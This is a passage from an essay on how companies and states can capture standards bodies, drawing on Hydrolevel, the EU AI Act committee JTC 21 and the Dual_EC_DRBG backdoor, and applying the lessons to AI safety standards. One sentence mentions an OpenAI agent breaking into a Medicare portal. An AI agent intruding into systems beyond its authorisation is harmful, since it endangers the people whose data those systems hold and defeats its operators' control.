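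The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the boiler safety code, and a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, John James, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted it. Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a teaching case, reconstructs what happened:

1. James and a colleague had dinner in Chicago with the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, who agreed with their reading of the code.
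2. James drafted a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a delay. Hardin suggested changes to it.
3. ASME's staff passed the letter to the right subcommittee chairman, who was Hardin.
4. Hardin wrote the reply, without consulting the rest of the subcommittee, and said the cutoff must act immediately. It went out on ASME's stationery over a staff member's signature.
5. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed customers the letter as evidence against Hydrolevel's device.

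By the time Hydrolevel asked for a correction in 1972, James chaired the subcommittee. He stayed out of the discussion but helped draft a key part of the response. Hydrolevel later went bankrupt.

McDonnell & Miller settled for $750,000 and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, for $75,000. ASME fought the case, arguing that it had gained nothing from the letter, and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) made the society liable for what its volunteers did with its apparent authority. The justices reasoned that a standards body is best placed to prevent such abuse, and that a softer rule would encourage it not to look for any. After a retrial over damages, ASME paid $4.75 million. It now publishes its interpretations and has at least five people review each one, up from a minimum of two.

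Someone might send a similar letter about AI, asking whether a lightly updated model counts as new and needs new tests. If an employee of one lab chaired the committee that answered, a reply of a few sentences could delay a competitor's release by months.

### Outspending everyone else

Companies can also influence a standard without any plot, by paying more people to attend for longer. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) looked for this on JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had a view before it started counting. It found 143 people who said online that they were involved:

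| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office, which small organisations can't do. One anonymous expert described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who, the expert later realised, all had the same line manager.

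Money also helps before anyone votes. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, told the Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it, and everyone else then argues about the company's text. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants preferred best-practice standards to enforceable requirements.

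The count probably missed many of the committee's members, and it relied largely on LinkedIn, where a consultant has more reason to advertise committee work than a trade union official. A corporate majority also doesn't prove the standards are weak, since companies employ most of the engineers who understand the systems. The European Commission (2025) told the Observatory that inclusiveness was a priority. It acknowledged that industry still had a majority but said societal groups were better represented than in work on other safety laws.

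A better count would be hard to make because CEN-CENELEC publishes no list of participants, and its code of conduct forbids them from revealing each other's names or employers. When the Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the European Commission replied that the responsible department had no documents showing them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025.

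### Influence by a state

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating the random numbers used to make encryption keys. NIST published it in 2006 as one of four recommended methods, and ISO also adopted it. Its main sponsor was the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones.

The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, which the standard supplied without fully explaining where they came from. The generator starts with a secret number *s*. It publishes most of the digits of *sQ*'s position, and gets its next secret number from *sP*. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could find *sQ* by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and then calculate

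*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The result reveals the generator's next secret number, and with it every later "random" number. About 32 bytes of output would be enough.

Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *d*. But documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme to influence encryption standards, and in September that year NIST advised people to stop using the method. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, a security company, $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST dropped the method in 2014, nearly seven years after the public warning.

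The possible back door also endangered Americans. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that someone had replaced *Q* with a different point, presumably one whose secret number they knew.

Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem because the standard was public. Outsiders could not inspect a secret test of an AI model's hacking ability in the same way. An intelligence agency that helped write the test might want a threshold that did not restrict the tools it prefers, and the labs might not know enough to object.

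### How labs could use a standards body against competitors

A body run by a few labs could base its standards on its members' own safety policies and set thresholds that they already meet. Suppose six labs' safeguards stop between 90% and 97% of attacks in a standard test. If the threshold is 90%, all six pass without improving anything, and a newcomer at 88% looks reckless. If the proposed threshold is 95%, at least one of the six would fail, which gives it a reason to vote against the proposal.

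Standards can also hurt smaller companies by imposing fixed costs. If testing a model costs $5 million, a lab with $10 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.05% of it on each model, while a company with $50 million spends 10%. Open-weight developers can't meet some requirements, such as withdrawing a flawed model or monitoring how people use it, however much they spend.

The labs could also define incidents narrowly. If only events that cause death or injury count, OpenAI could truthfully report no incidents even if its agent broke into the Medicare portal again. A narrow definition would mostly harm the public rather than competitors, so an open-weight developer might vote for it as readily as OpenAI would.

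According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wrote that the calls for safety cooperation look like a disguised anticompetitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" labs write everyone's safety rules. 李's article for Wallstreetcn reports that some people in the industry fear the planned Authority would keep competitors, especially open-source developers, out of standard-setting. Critics of the labs have their own interests too. Cohere, for example, also sells models and would benefit from lighter rules.

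The usual reply is that only a few companies build models that need this kind of testing. Hassabis's plan and the planned Authority would both start with the most capable models, so a university or start-up that adapts someone else's model would probably pay nothing.

That is a good answer for most developers, but it doesn't help a serious challenger, which would start paying around the time it became good enough to compete. A company one year behind the leaders reaches any fixed capability threshold a year after them. The Authority could keep raising the threshold to cover only the leaders, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a better model exists. So more companies will probably need testing, and those exempt today need a say in rules they may face next year.

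The cost problem is easier to solve. If members paid 0.1% of their revenue, a company with $50 million would pay $50,000 and a lab with $10 billion would pay $10 million. The large labs would be subsidising their competitors' tests, and their willingness to pay would be decent evidence of why they wanted the rules.

### Telling a protective rule from an exclusionary one

On antitrust, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce takes the position that existing law can already recognise "genuine, narrowly tailored" cooperation. Whether a rule is narrow is much easier to check than whether its supporters are sincere. Allied Tube was partly sincere in opposing plastic conduit, and there was a real concern that it might give off toxic fumes when a tall building burned. But the 1984 edition of the code allowed plastic in buildings of fewer than three storeys, which addressed the concern about tall buildings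 without excluding plastic from houses.

Suppose a standards body proposes to ban releasing open weights above some capability level, and its members say that attackers can easily remove an open model's safeguards. An independent tester could give skilled attackers the same budget to get dangerous help from open and closed models of similar ability. If the attackers succeed 95% of the time with the open models and 20% with the closed ones, the rule addresses a real difference. If the closed models fail 90% of the time, the rule mostly protects the closed labs' sales. The tester should also try narrower rules, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data of open models, to see whether they would work nearly as well.

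Members' test results are also useful evidence of capture. If each model had a 10% chance of failing a demanding test, 30 models would all pass only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If a body's members have passed 30 times out of 30, they may be unusually careful, but it is more likely that the test is easy. The suspicion of capture grows if outsiders keep failing, though they may be worse at safety. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the models that fail are more dangerous than those that pass.

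### Which safeguards have worked

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits standards developers and expects them to balance their committees. No single interest category, such as producers or users, should make up more than a third of a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority of any other committee. Under the stricter limit, a committee with six labs would need at least 12 other members. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking a secret file, adding those 12 members would almost triple the risk of a leak.

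A balanced committee doesn't prevent capture if another body makes the final decision. The fire association's panel had approved plastic conduit, but steel companies overturned the decision by packing the larger meeting that voted on it. The association now makes new members wait 180 days before they can vote at that meeting. Updegrove considered a similar wait for ISO committees, but worried that it would shut out people with a real interest in a standard who learned about it late.

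Appeals have a poor record in these cases. The fire association found no violation of its own rules. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against OOXML's approval, but according to Updegrove's *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008), none of them won the two-thirds support from ISO's and the IEC's management boards that they needed to proceed. Indian Head and Hydrolevel both eventually won money in court, but the Supreme Court ruled eight and 11 years after the events, and one of the companies had gone bankrupt.

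Public-interest directors need more than a formal majority. FINRA has had public governors for years, and its staff still failed to investigate Allen Stanford properly. The directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent owed a duty to its mission rather than to investors when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors responsible left the board. Directors of a safety body would have a similar problem if its members could all resign and start a new body.

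Guaranteed funding weakens companies' threat to stop paying for a standards body. In 2002 Congress replaced voluntary donations to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, with compulsory fees on public companies. Companies could no longer withhold money over a rule they disliked, but they could still appeal to Congress. At a hearing in 2009, legislators threatened to intervene over the board's rules on valuing assets, and three weeks later the board relaxed them. Labs could achieve nearly the same effect as compulsory fees by paying several years' funding into a trust in advance.

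Dissents can embarrass a standards body without changing its decision. Internet News' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008) reported that after the OOXML appeals failed, six national members publicly questioned whether ISO was still relevant. The standard remained in place, but a published dissent may still help a government decide whether to write a standard into law.

Government observers have a better record at catching bad drafts than at correcting an unbalanced committee. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all its draft standards for the AI Act. They can warn the committee early that the Commission would reject a draft. But they don't write the text, and their department couldn't say who employed the people who did. Experts in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting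 process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want the Commission to preside over the drafting of such standards. That would reduce companies' influence and increase the state's, and Dual_EC_DRBG is a reason not to assume that the state will always use its influence well.

Several of these safeguards require people outside the labs to see confidential material:

| Safeguard | What outsiders need to see | Conflict with secrecy |
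|---|---|---|
| Balance rule | Everything the committee votes on | Severe for test questions, slight for report formats |
| Appeals | The evidence behind a decision | Moderate; a small vetted panel could hear them |
| Public-interest directors | Test results and the reasons for decisions | Slight, if the directors are vetted |
| Guaranteed funding | Budgets and contracts | None |
| Published dissents | What the majority decided and why | Moderate; a dissent could reveal which model failed |
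| Government observers | Meetings, drafts and some results | Slight for weapons data, but labs may fear giving evidence to a regulator |

JTC 21 keeps its participants' affiliations confidential, even though the standards it writes are for publication. Labs have a much better reason to keep their test questions secret, because publishing them could help someone build a weapon. A safety body could still publish its members' names, employers, clients and votes, which carry no such risk.
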